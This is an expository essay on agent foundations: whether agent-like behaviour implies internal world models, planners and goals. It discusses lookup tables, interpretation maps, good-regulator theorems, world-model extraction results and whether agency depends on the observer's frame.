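When someone takes an umbrella, we usually suppose that something inside them represents the weather, something represents what they want, and some process uses both to choose. If agent-like behaviour guaranteed parts like these, an observer could infer them without looking inside the system. The main objection is that a long enough list of instructions could produce the same behaviour without any of these parts.

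### The lookup table

A *lookup table* has a row for every sequence of readings a system could receive, and each row gives an action. The system finds the row for what it has observed so far and does what it says. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) describes such tables as an obvious problem for anyone who hopes to infer structure from behaviour. The argument is:

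1. For any deterministic behaviour over a limited period, there is a lookup table that would produce it.
2. A lookup table has no beliefs, no model of the world and no planner.
3. So behaviour over a limited period can't guarantee that a system has them.

The table exists as a mathematical object, but it would be enormous. For a system with two possible readings that acts 100 times, the table needs about $10^{30}$ rows. Altair agrees that a table has no agent-like structure, and responds by limiting which systems are considered. A limit on size would exclude most tables. We could also test systems in more environments, since a finite table has no rows for situations its author left out.

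Others think the lookup table does have beliefs. On Dennett's account, a table that behaved exactly like a person would be a believer, because taking the intentional stance would let us predict its behavior as well as the person's. A more recent definition has a similar consequence, even though that definition depends on what happens inside the system.

### Interpretation maps

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer who knows exactly how a system works inside can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs. They build on a 2021 paper by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor.

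An *interpretation map* $\psi$ assigns to each internal state $m$ a probability distribution over the hidden states of some world. The observer also supplies a model $\kappa$ of that world. If the world is in hidden state $h$ and the system does $a$, then $\kappa(h',i\mid h,a)$ is the probability that the world moves to $h'$ and sends the reading $i$. Suppose the system takes the action $\omega(m)$, receives $i$ and moves to the internal state $m'$. The map is consistent if the belief assigned to $m'$ is the one that Bayes' rule gives:

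$$\psi(h'\mid m')=\frac{\sum_h \kappa(h',i\mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h\mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''}\kappa(h'',i\mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h\mid m)}$$

The hidden world, like McGregor and colleagues' teleo-environments, doesn't have to resemble the real one. The system may do anything when it receives a reading that is impossible under the model.

To attribute a goal as well, the observer adds a reward for each combination of hidden state and action. The model and the rewards form a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent must infer the state of the world from its readings. The system solves the problem if, in every internal state, it takes the best action for the belief assigned to that state. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation.

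Consider a mechanical mouse with two internal states, L and R, which record whether it last smelled food on the left or on the right. It goes left in L and right in R. Suppose we say that it believes food appears on a random side at each step and that the smell comes from the correct side 80% of the time. After a smell from the left, the probability that the food is on the left is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

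whatever the mouse smelled before. We can therefore assign L the belief "left with probability 0.8" and R the belief "left with probability 0.2", and the map is consistent. If choosing the side with the food is worth 1 and choosing the other side is worth 0, going left in L is worth 0.8 and going right is worth 0.2. The same calculation favours going right in R, so the mouse solves the problem.

Now suppose we say the mouse believes the food never moves. Two smells from the left should then leave it more confident than one, because the odds go from 4:1 to 16:1. But the mouse is in L in both cases, and L can correspond to only one belief. The only consistent maps make the mouse completely certain of one side in both states, so that no smell can change its mind. A mouse that wanted food and was certain the food was on the left would always go left, and this one doesn't. So we can't say that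 the mouse wants food, believes the food stays put, and believes the smell is right 80% of the time.

This rules out some interpretations but still allows many. We could just as consistently say that the mouse believes the smell is right only 20% of the time and wants to avoid the food. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which every reward is zero and the hidden world has only one state, so the beliefs never need to change.

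Biehl and Virgo built a richer example from a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If the number is 0 and the machine receives reading 1, the number changes to 0.25, as Bayes' rule requires in Sondik's problem.

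Unlike teleo-environments, interpretation maps depend on a system's internal states as well as its policy. Suppose two mice always go left, but one records the last smell and the other has only one internal state. The mice behave identically, but we can interpret only the first as repeatedly changing its beliefs about the food while still preferring the left.

The lookup table has enough internal states. It must record its readings to find the right row, and an observer can assign each record the belief a perfect Bayesian would have after those readings. A table copied from an ideal agent therefore has beliefs in this sense.

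People may fit the definition less well than the table does. It requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, so someone who reasons only approximately won't count as having the beliefs and goals we would naturally attribute to them. Biehl and Virgo say they made these assumptions for precision, not realism.

### Good regulators

A different line of argument starts with competence. A *regulator* is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The claim in the title became influential, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

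The theorem shows that, among regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest have a fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this correspondence a model. But suppose a woman owns two umbrellas and tosses a coin on rainy days to decide which to take. She always stays dry, although her choice of umbrella isn't a fixed response to the weather. The theorem excludes her as "unnecessarily complex", so, as Virgo and colleagues note, it covers only some good regulators.

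The theorem's definition of a model is also too broad. As Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025), the supposed model can be a constant function, which gives the same action for every state. For example, a man who takes an umbrella every day stays dry, and he qualifies because his response to each kind of weather is fixed, even though he may know nothing about the weather.

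Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, by changing what "model" means. It applies to deterministic systems and works like this:

1. The observer chooses a *good set*, which contains the combinations of internal state and environment state that count as success.
2. The observer looks for a *regulating set*, a non-empty part of the good set that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. If there is one, the system is a good regulator.
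3. The observer says that a system in a given internal state believes that its environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that internal state.

The beliefs attributed to the system are lists of possible states, without probabilities. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change as a sensible reasoner's would. After taking an action and receiving a reading, such a reasoner can work out which states are now possible, and may also forget some of what it has learned. The attributed beliefs also always imply that the system is currently succeeding.

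For example, take a heater that warms a room by one degree per step when it is on, in a room that cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The good set contains every combination in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, the system repeats four combinations for ever:

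| Heater | Room | Next heater | Next room |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 20 | Off | 21 |
| Off | 21 | Off | 20 |
| Off | 20 | On | 19 |
| On | 19 | On | 20 |

These four make up a regulating set, so we can say the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. If the heater is on, the room should be at 20 or 21 degrees after the next step, and a reading of 21 shows which. The thermostat then switches the heater off, and we say it believes the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is true but less precise than the reading, so the thermostat has forgotten the exact temperature.

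If we had chosen 18 to 22 degrees as the good set, we could have used a larger regulating set. We would then attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat, namely that the room was between 18 and 21 degrees when the heater was on, and between 19 and 22 when it was off.

A doorstop also satisfies the theorem, but it has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it, that the door is somewhere in the regulating set, can never change. The rock in the pipe is assigned the same sort of belief about the water. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and don't think we have to take them seriously. They expect a detective's model to be non-trivial, because what the detective does next depends on a long exchange with the surroundings. They call this being "intertwined" with the environment, but don't offer a way to measure it.

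Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model, because a designer can make a simple regulator, such as a doorstop, without building a model first.

### Extracting a model from competence

A doorstop is good at only one thing. Richens and colleagues ask what follows if a system can achieve many different goals, and they require its model to match the real world. They make these assumptions:

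- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The probabilities that govern the environment don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions and follows a deterministic policy.
- The agent can accept any goal made of subgoals in a fixed order, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
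- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

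If $P=0.75$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.065. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same guarantee if it can handle goals of depth 901. Rare events are harder to recover. With $P=0.001$ and the original values of $n$ and $\delta$, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so the agent may know very little about such events.

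The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, Kenton and colleagues' mouse on ice ends up on the right three times out of four when it tries to go right. We give it the goal of either pressing the blue lever and then succeeding in at most $r$ of ten attempts to go right, or pressing the red lever and then succeeding in more than $r$. The mouse can't affect how often it slips, so it should press the lever for the more likely result. An ideal mouse presses red for every $r$ up to 7 and blue from 8 onwards. The switch at 8 shows that its chance of success on each attempt is between about 0.74 and 0.84.

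*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) recovers the probability from simpler bets. Suppose the mouse can bet either on slipping on one attempt or on succeeding on $s$ attempts in a row. The probability of a single slip is 0.25, compared with 0.32 for four successes in a row and 0.24 for five. An ideal mouse therefore bets on the successes when $s=4$ and on the slip when $s=5$. From these two bets, we can infer that the chance of slipping is between 0.245 and 0.276.

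Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state, provided that $\delta$ is less than 1/2. He points out the odd consequence that an optimal agent must contain a model of how the states change even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the theorist defines the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent would not need such a model.

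He also notes that an agent can win these bets by moving at random after its first action, because there is no time limit. Only that first action, choosing the lever, requires intelligence. The theorem is therefore less surprising than it may first appear, since an agent that reliably bets correctly on how the world works must have information about it. The remaining question is how many real systems are competent at so many goals.

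In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent meets the required standard on every goal. They prove that, for any $\delta$ below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone falls short of that standard on some long goal. Small errors compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 successive subgoals succeeds only 37% as often as an ideal one.

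They therefore assume competence only on goals that depend on one particular transition, such as the mouse's attempt to go right. With the same numbers as before, their error bound is 0.030 instead of 0.065. An agent can then have an accurate model of the parts of the world it deals with well and a completely wrong model of the rest. But their procedure for certifying that the agent understands a transition takes that transition's true probability as an input, so the observer must already know it.

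Richens and colleagues' experiment also suggests that an agent can contain a world model without being competent at every goal. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but a simplified version of their procedure still recovered the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

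The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve with its next action, we cannot infer the size of any probability from its policy. A mouse that wants to be on the right after one move only has to know that trying to go right works better than trying to go left, which could be true whether going right succeeds 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

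The theorem does not cover the thermostat, the bacterium or AlphaGo's policy network, because nobody can give them a new goal. It applies more naturally to people and language models, which can take instructions, but the observer must still know which goal the agent is pursuing at each moment. Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference. Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model. Their own method works out a model from a policy and a goal. Someone trying to discover whether an unfamiliar system is an agent has only the policy.

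In a related result from 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that agents that adapt to changes in their environment, as Kenton and colleagues' agents do, must have learned a causal model. Such a model contains more than the probabilities an agent needs for new goals. Suppose a fridge's light always comes on as its door opens. A robot can use this regularity to achieve many goals without knowing whether the door controls the light or the light controls the door. But if someone removes the bulb, the robot needs to know which controls which to predict whether the door will still open.

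### The agent structure problem

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. A lookup table copied from a general agent would make the same choices, so an observer could extract the same model from it. To rule out the table, we would need a theorem about how the system works inside.

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth gave his own version of the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress. He uses the name *selection theorem* for the general kind of result that starts with a large class of systems and proves something about the internal structure of those that perform well.

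Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model that learns from observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results. *Agent*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, adds a boundary and channels for input and output. It also gives an informal argument for the world model. Actions that work in one environment will fail in another, so a system that succeeds in many environments must find out which one it is in and choose accordingly, which requires some kind of model.

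This argument shows that the system must respond to information, but the response can be very simple. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that if you drop a sugar cube into a tray of *E. coli*, the bacteria will soon converge on it. They follow a simple rule for when to turn, which works wherever the cube lands. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, which can be solved by keeping to the left-hand wall. He concludes that the environments must be diverse enough that such simple rules fail.

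He then imagines running every policy in every environment and discarding those that perform badly or have long descriptions. A number between 0 and 1 would measure how agent-like the structure of each remaining policy is. He would like a formula for the least agent structure a policy could have, given the length of its description, how long it ran and how close it came to ideal performance. This minimum would approach 1 as the run got longer and the performance got closer to ideal.

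If the limit on length is too strict, no policy performs well, since a ten-line program can't do much. Altair therefore proposes a limit at least as long as some genuine agent. But this also admits every simpler trick of the same length or less, so the theorem would have to show that none of them performs as well as the agent.

Nobody has proved such a theorem. Altair says there isn't even a conjecture yet, because a conjecture needs precise terms and nobody has defined "agent structure". Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture". The extraction theorems come close to proving one item on Altair's list of possible results, that successful policies contain a model of their environment, but they don't show whether those policies also contain a planner or a representation of values.

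The claim could also be false. A commenter on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* suggested a pathogen and a nuclear bomb as possible counterexamples. A pathogen steers a whole population towards coughing without planning anything, and a nuclear bomb reliably changes things far away. The commenter didn't think either refuted the claim, since the bomb produces disorder rather than hitting a narrow target, and something with goals arguably must have built the pathogen. Dovetail would welcome a real counterexample, because systems that perform well without being agents might be safer to build.

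### What counts as having a model

Some of the disagreement about whether agents need models comes from the word. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says that even among AI researchers the concept remains loosely defined. The results above use at least five senses of it:

| Source | What having a model requires | Something simple that has one |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A fixed response to each state of the world | A man who takes an umbrella every day |
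| Biehl and Virgo | Internal states that an observer can read as probabilities updated by Bayes' rule | Any machine, if the hidden world has one state |
| Virgo and colleagues | Internal states that an observer can read as lists of possibilities | A doorstop |
| Richens and colleagues | Choices from which an observer can calculate the true probabilities | A table copied from a general agent |
| Altair | A part that learns about the world and that a planner uses | No simple example known |

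The sense in the last row is closest to what people usually mean by planning a route with a mental map. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses a similarly strict sense, which requires an internal belief about the state of the world, a way to update that belief, and a model the agent can run before it acts to predict what its actions would do.

Testing whether a system has a model in this stricter sense probably requires looking inside it and changing something. Suppose a delivery robot plans its routes with a stored map, and an engineer deletes a bridge from the map. The robot will stop using that bridge on every route, including routes it has never driven. If the robot used a lookup table instead, the engineer would have to change a separate row for every journey that crossed the bridge.

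In similar experiments on neural networks, researchers find activity that seems to represent the position in a game, alter it, and check whether the network moves as if the position had changed. Richens and colleagues point out that a probe trained to find such a representation may itself supply part of the model. They also see a risk of circular reasoning, because expecting a sensible response to every such change already assumes that the network has a causal model. That is a good reason not to assume the response in a proof, but an experiment can test for it, since the network may fail to respond, as the robot would if it kept driving to the deleted bridge.

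## Whether agency belongs to the system or to the observer's description

Every test of agency so far has required the observer to choose something, such as a boundary, a list of goals or the variables in a causal model. Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. In their view, a system is an agent only relative to a *reference frame*, the set of commitments an observer makes before judging it.

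### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues start from four conditions for agency, which they adapt from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. They argue that an observer can't apply any of them without settling something else first:

| Condition | What the observer must settle |
|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | Where the boundary lies |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables to use when tracing causes |
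| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful rather than trivial |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions.
2. Whether it meets each condition depends on a further commitment.
3. The choice of that commitment is arbitrary.
4. So whether the system is an agent depends on arbitrary choices.

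Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical" and leave it to later work to define a frame formally and prove the main claim. They expect the conclusion to hold however people define agency.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary between an agent and its surroundings with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which we can count a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Jiang showed that moving a boundary can change which policy is best. But choosing a boundary also means choosing what to ask about. The weight of a suitcase depends on whether the coat is inside it, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

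One proposed condition for agency is that a system be the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could call falling the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues turn to Kenton and colleagues' procedure, whose results depend on the variables in the model. They claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another shows that there isn't one. However, a model that omits relevant variables may fail to reveal an agent that is there. To support their claim, Abel and colleagues would need a case in which two models include all the relevant variables and the procedure still gives different results, and they don't provide one.

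The argument is more convincing for goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a reward of zero fits any behaviour. An observer therefore needs some principle for excluding trivial goals. This doesn't show that the choice of principle is arbitrary, and it isn't arbitrary if some principles are more defensible than others. Abel and colleagues list candidates, including simplicity and usefulness, and say that it is unclear which principles for selecting a frame are "defensible".

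Abel and colleagues quote a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it never changes its rule. Whether it counts as adaptive depends on whether a change of output is enough or the rule itself must change. People who use different standards can agree about everything the thermostat does, and both of their descriptions can be factual, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

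The premises are also narrower than the conclusion, which covers any measurement of any system's agency. Abel and colleagues say that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another, and that there "exist cases" in which the source of action depends on the variables. They could reply that an observer always uses some frame. That is true, but when every sensible frame gives the same answer, it makes no practical difference which one the observer picks.

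### What "relative" might mean

People who say that agency is relative may be making any of these claims:

- A judgement about agency needs a frame.
- The choice of frame is arbitrary.
- There is no fact about whether a system is an agent.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that judgements about agency need a frame, but it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary. A teacher needs a marking scheme to mark an arithmetic test, for example, but a scheme that gave all the marks for neat handwriting would be a bad one.

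Even if the choice of frame is arbitrary, there are still facts about what is true in each frame. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. We can use either frame, but it would be false to say that she is moving at 50 km/h relative to the track. Similarly, by Kenton and colleagues' test, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is. Both statements can be true. But the question "is it an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies the system and the test.

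We can convert a passenger's speed relative to the train into their speed relative to the ground by adding the train's speed. A theory of agency needs a similar rule, but nobody has given one. Without it, knowing whether a system is an agent in one frame doesn't tell us whether it is an agent in another, or which verdicts all reasonable frames share.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* replies to Abel and colleagues. It objects that their view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not an objective feature of anything. This objection wrongly assumes that a property can't be objective if it depends on a frame. The passenger's speed relative to the track depends on a frame, but it is still objective.

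The same paper proposes a test meant to depend only on how a system processes information. Class I systems react to their present input and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but follow a fixed rule. Class III systems change their own rule as a result of what they do. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

This test also seems to need a frame. For example, a thermostat might switch its heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, what it does depends on whether the heater is already on. If the switch is part of the thermostat, the thermostat has a memory and belongs in Class II. If the switch is part of the surroundings and the thermostat reads its position, the thermostat has no memory and belongs in Class I. The paper lists "on/off" thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, although engineers generally use the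 two terms for the same kind of control.

The line between Class II and Class III has a similar problem. A neural network in training changes its rule if we take the rule to be its weights, but not if we treat the weights as memory and the training program as a fixed rule for updating them. So an observer who uses these classes still has to choose a boundary and decide what counts as a change of rule, which are two of the commitments in Abel and colleagues' frame.

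### Patterns that are there to be found

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a position between the view that beliefs are things in the head and the view that they exist only in an observer's interpretation. He began with pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so that the rows together form five black bars, but some of the dots are the wrong color.

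Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, we can instead send a short description of the bars and a list of the errors. Each error's position takes at most ten bits, so the list takes at most 90. If every dot has an even chance of being wrong, describing the bars saves nothing, and the bars are no longer visible. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone can find that description.

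He then applied this to agents. One can build a chess-playing computer inside the Game of Life. Someone who saw only cells would have to follow a few trillion of them through several hundred thousand steps to predict the next move. Someone who guessed that the cells were playing chess could often work out the likely move in their head. This shortcut exists whether or not anyone uses it, though an observer has to take the intentional stance to use it.

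Dennett accepts that seeing a system as an agent requires the observer to adopt a stance, but he doesn't think all stances are equally good. He points out that astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has predicted events from those patterns well enough to get rich by betting.

Dennett does accept that some questions about belief have no answer. Suppose Brown and Jones have different accounts of what their friend Ella believes and wants. Brown expects her to order steak and Jones expects lobster. Over years of such disagreements, each is right about as often as the other, and neither finds a way to improve. Dennett holds that both may have found real patterns, and that no deeper fact would show which of them had described her real beliefs.

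The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival accounts like Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thought this understated the problem, because temperature forecasts in the two scales are equivalent, whereas Brown and Jones make different predictions. Although there is no answer as to which of them is right, someone who predicted Ella's choices no better than chance would still be wrong about her.

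Virgo and colleagues cite Dennett's paper to make a similar point about their theorem on regulators. Their observer chooses the system's boundary, its goal and an account of how it achieves that goal, but they say that the choice "is not arbitrary", because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. The thermostat discussed earlier switches its heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, in a room that warms or cools by one degree per step. An observer can choose what to treat as its goal, but the thermostat's behaviour determines whether that interpretation works. If the goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees, the theorem supplies suitable beliefs. But no set of beliefs makes the thermostat a good regulator for the goal of keeping the room at exactly 20 degrees, because the room never stays at 20 for two steps in a row.

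Dennett's definition is too broad to identify agents by itself. If we record the position of his lectern every second for a day, we get 86,400 identical entries. "It wants to stay where it is" is much shorter, so it describes a real pattern. But "it stays where it is" describes the same pattern without mentioning a desire. To justify talking about desires, we need to compare the intentional description with the best alternative, not just with the raw data. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison, but their result depends on which alternatives they allow and on the language they use to measure description length.

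Millhouse (2021) proposes a criterion meant to be more realist than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. On this criterion, if the system instantiates the pattern well, a short program can do the interpreting. For example, a short rule converts the angles of a clock's hands into the time. We could also interpret a stone's vibrations as a game of chess, but we would probably need a huge table that assigned a move to each state of the stone, and all the chess would be in the table. The criterion is a good way to exclude contrived interpretations, but it doesn't entirely remove the observer's choice, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

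*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* connects Dennett's idea of real patterns with theories of how the brain predicts its input, and suggests that our everyday picture of the world represents a structure in sensory data. Creatures with different senses could then find different patterns without any of them being mistaken. Dennett also allowed for this, but said that patterns exist even when we miss them.

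### Goals that come from the system itself

A realist can object that all these observers should look for goals in the system itself. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* uses a working definition that allows any agent to have any goal, but notes that stronger definitions require the goals to be in some way intrinsic to the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues give a stronger definition of this kind, since a cell's goal of maintaining itself is intrinsic to the cell, which would otherwise cease to exist.

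Virgo and colleagues suggest a way to formalise this. The observer would count every state in which the system still exists as a success, instead of choosing which states count. A bacterium that starves would then have failed whether or not a biologist was watching.

This greatly reduces the observer's freedom, but some choices remain. The observer must still decide when a system has stopped existing, and Beer and colleagues found that even for a glider, the answer depends on whether one that briefly breaks up and reassembles counts as having survived. The proposal also assumes that only self-maintenance gives a system goals of its own. Someone who thinks a chess program wants to win will reject that assumption, and examining the program won't settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree that it doesn't maintain itself.

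The realist could defend the assumption by showing that it is useful. If self-maintaining systems turned out to share many other properties that chess programs lack, biologists would have a good reason to classify them separately. But this would be a reason to choose a particular frame, and whether a system is an agent could still depend on the frame chosen.

Virgo and colleagues mention two other ways to do without the observer's choices. One is to study together every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving that goal. The other is to rank the choices by a numerical score. The scoring rule would need its own justification, but people might agree more easily on one rule than on a separate frame for each system.

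### How this differs from AIXI's dependence on a machine

Leike and Hutter call AIXI a "relative theory", and Orseau and colleagues subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency". The choice of reference machine can affect both theories, but it affects different things in each.

Changing AIXI's universal Turing machine can change how it acts. In the button example, an agent using one machine presses the button, while an agent using another waits forever and never learns what pressing it would do.

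A triangle moving through a maze takes the same path whichever machine an observer uses to describe it. Observers using different machines may disagree about whether to call the triangle an agent, but they have the same evidence, can compare their calculations, and can work out what each other's assumptions imply. Dependence on the choice of machine is therefore much less serious for a descriptive theory, at least while the observers only watch.

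The difference shrinks if observers also choose which experiments to run. Suppose an engineer is so sure that a machine is a mere device that she never tests how it behaves when its usual route is blocked. If only such a test would show that it seeks a goal, she will keep her opinion for the same reason AIXI keeps waiting. Her description can also have consequences if she acts on it, for example by leaving the machine unsupervised.

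### How much evidence it takes to change the verdict

Whether an observer concludes that the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon is an agent can depend on the odds the observer starts from. The agent description predicted the triangle's moves better by 6.85 nats, or about 9.9 bits, which multiplies the odds in favour of "agent" by about 940. Orseau and colleagues started from even odds. The table shows the final odds for observers who start from other odds.

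| Starting odds | Odds after the walk |
|---|---|
| Even | 940 to 1 for agent |
| 10 to 1 for device | 94 to 1 for agent |
| 940 to 1 for device | Even |
| 10,000 to 1 for device | 11 to 1 for device |

So an observer needs starting odds of more than about 940 to 1 in favor of "device" to still conclude that it is the more likely description. Such odds can be reasonable. Suppose a biologist is looking for microbes in a sample where only one moving speck in 10,000 is alive. She should start with odds of about 10,000 to 1 against a speck being alive, and after one such walk she should still think it is probably a grain of dust. Her starting odds come from experience, so they depend on the observer but aren't arbitrary.

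The result is less secure if the observers disagree about the language. A change of reference machine that favoured the device description by 10 bits would be just enough to reverse it, and 10 bits is a small difference between two programming languages.

More evidence can close gaps of this size. If the triangle started somewhere new each time and every walk favoured "agent" by 6.85 nats, an observer who began with odds of a million to one for "device" would be close to even after two walks and at about 840 to 1 for "agent" after three. Repeating the same walk would help much less, because the device description would learn to predict the moves.

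Orseau and colleagues say that the bias in a universal prior over devices quickly vanishes as evidence comes in. This is true of predictions, since observers with different machines will come to expect nearly the same moves. It isn't always true of the verdict. More data of the same kind won't bring observers together in these cases:

- Both descriptions make the same predictions, as they may for a thermostat. The odds then stay where they started.
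- The list of devices includes a general planner, which limits how far the evidence can favour "agent". With a 20-bit planner the limit is about a million to one, so someone who starts at ten million to one for "device" will never change their mind.
- One observer has left out a hypothesis altogether. The triangle that changed its target looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, and a longer record of the same walk would not have suggested this to them.
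- The observers mean different things by "agent", or have drawn different boundaries.

An experiment can sometimes separate the two descriptions when observation can't. If a thermostat's heater were rewired to cool the room, only a system that wanted the room warm and could learn about the change would stop switching the heater on.

No experiment can settle a disagreement between people who expect the same result from every experiment. Dennett mentions two observers who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Suppose a shop's till always rounds down to the nearest ten pence. One person says it is rounding down correctly, and another says it is trying to round to the nearest ten pence and makes a mistake whenever the last digit is above five. They predict the same total on every receipt. Dennett thought the question of which machine it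 really is has no answer. Virgo and colleagues say that if it does have one, the answer concerns something outside the system, such as what its designer intended, which the shopkeeper can ask the manufacturer about. For an organism, they suggest, the attributed goal might stand in for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history, which a biologist can investigate but can't determine from its present behaviour.
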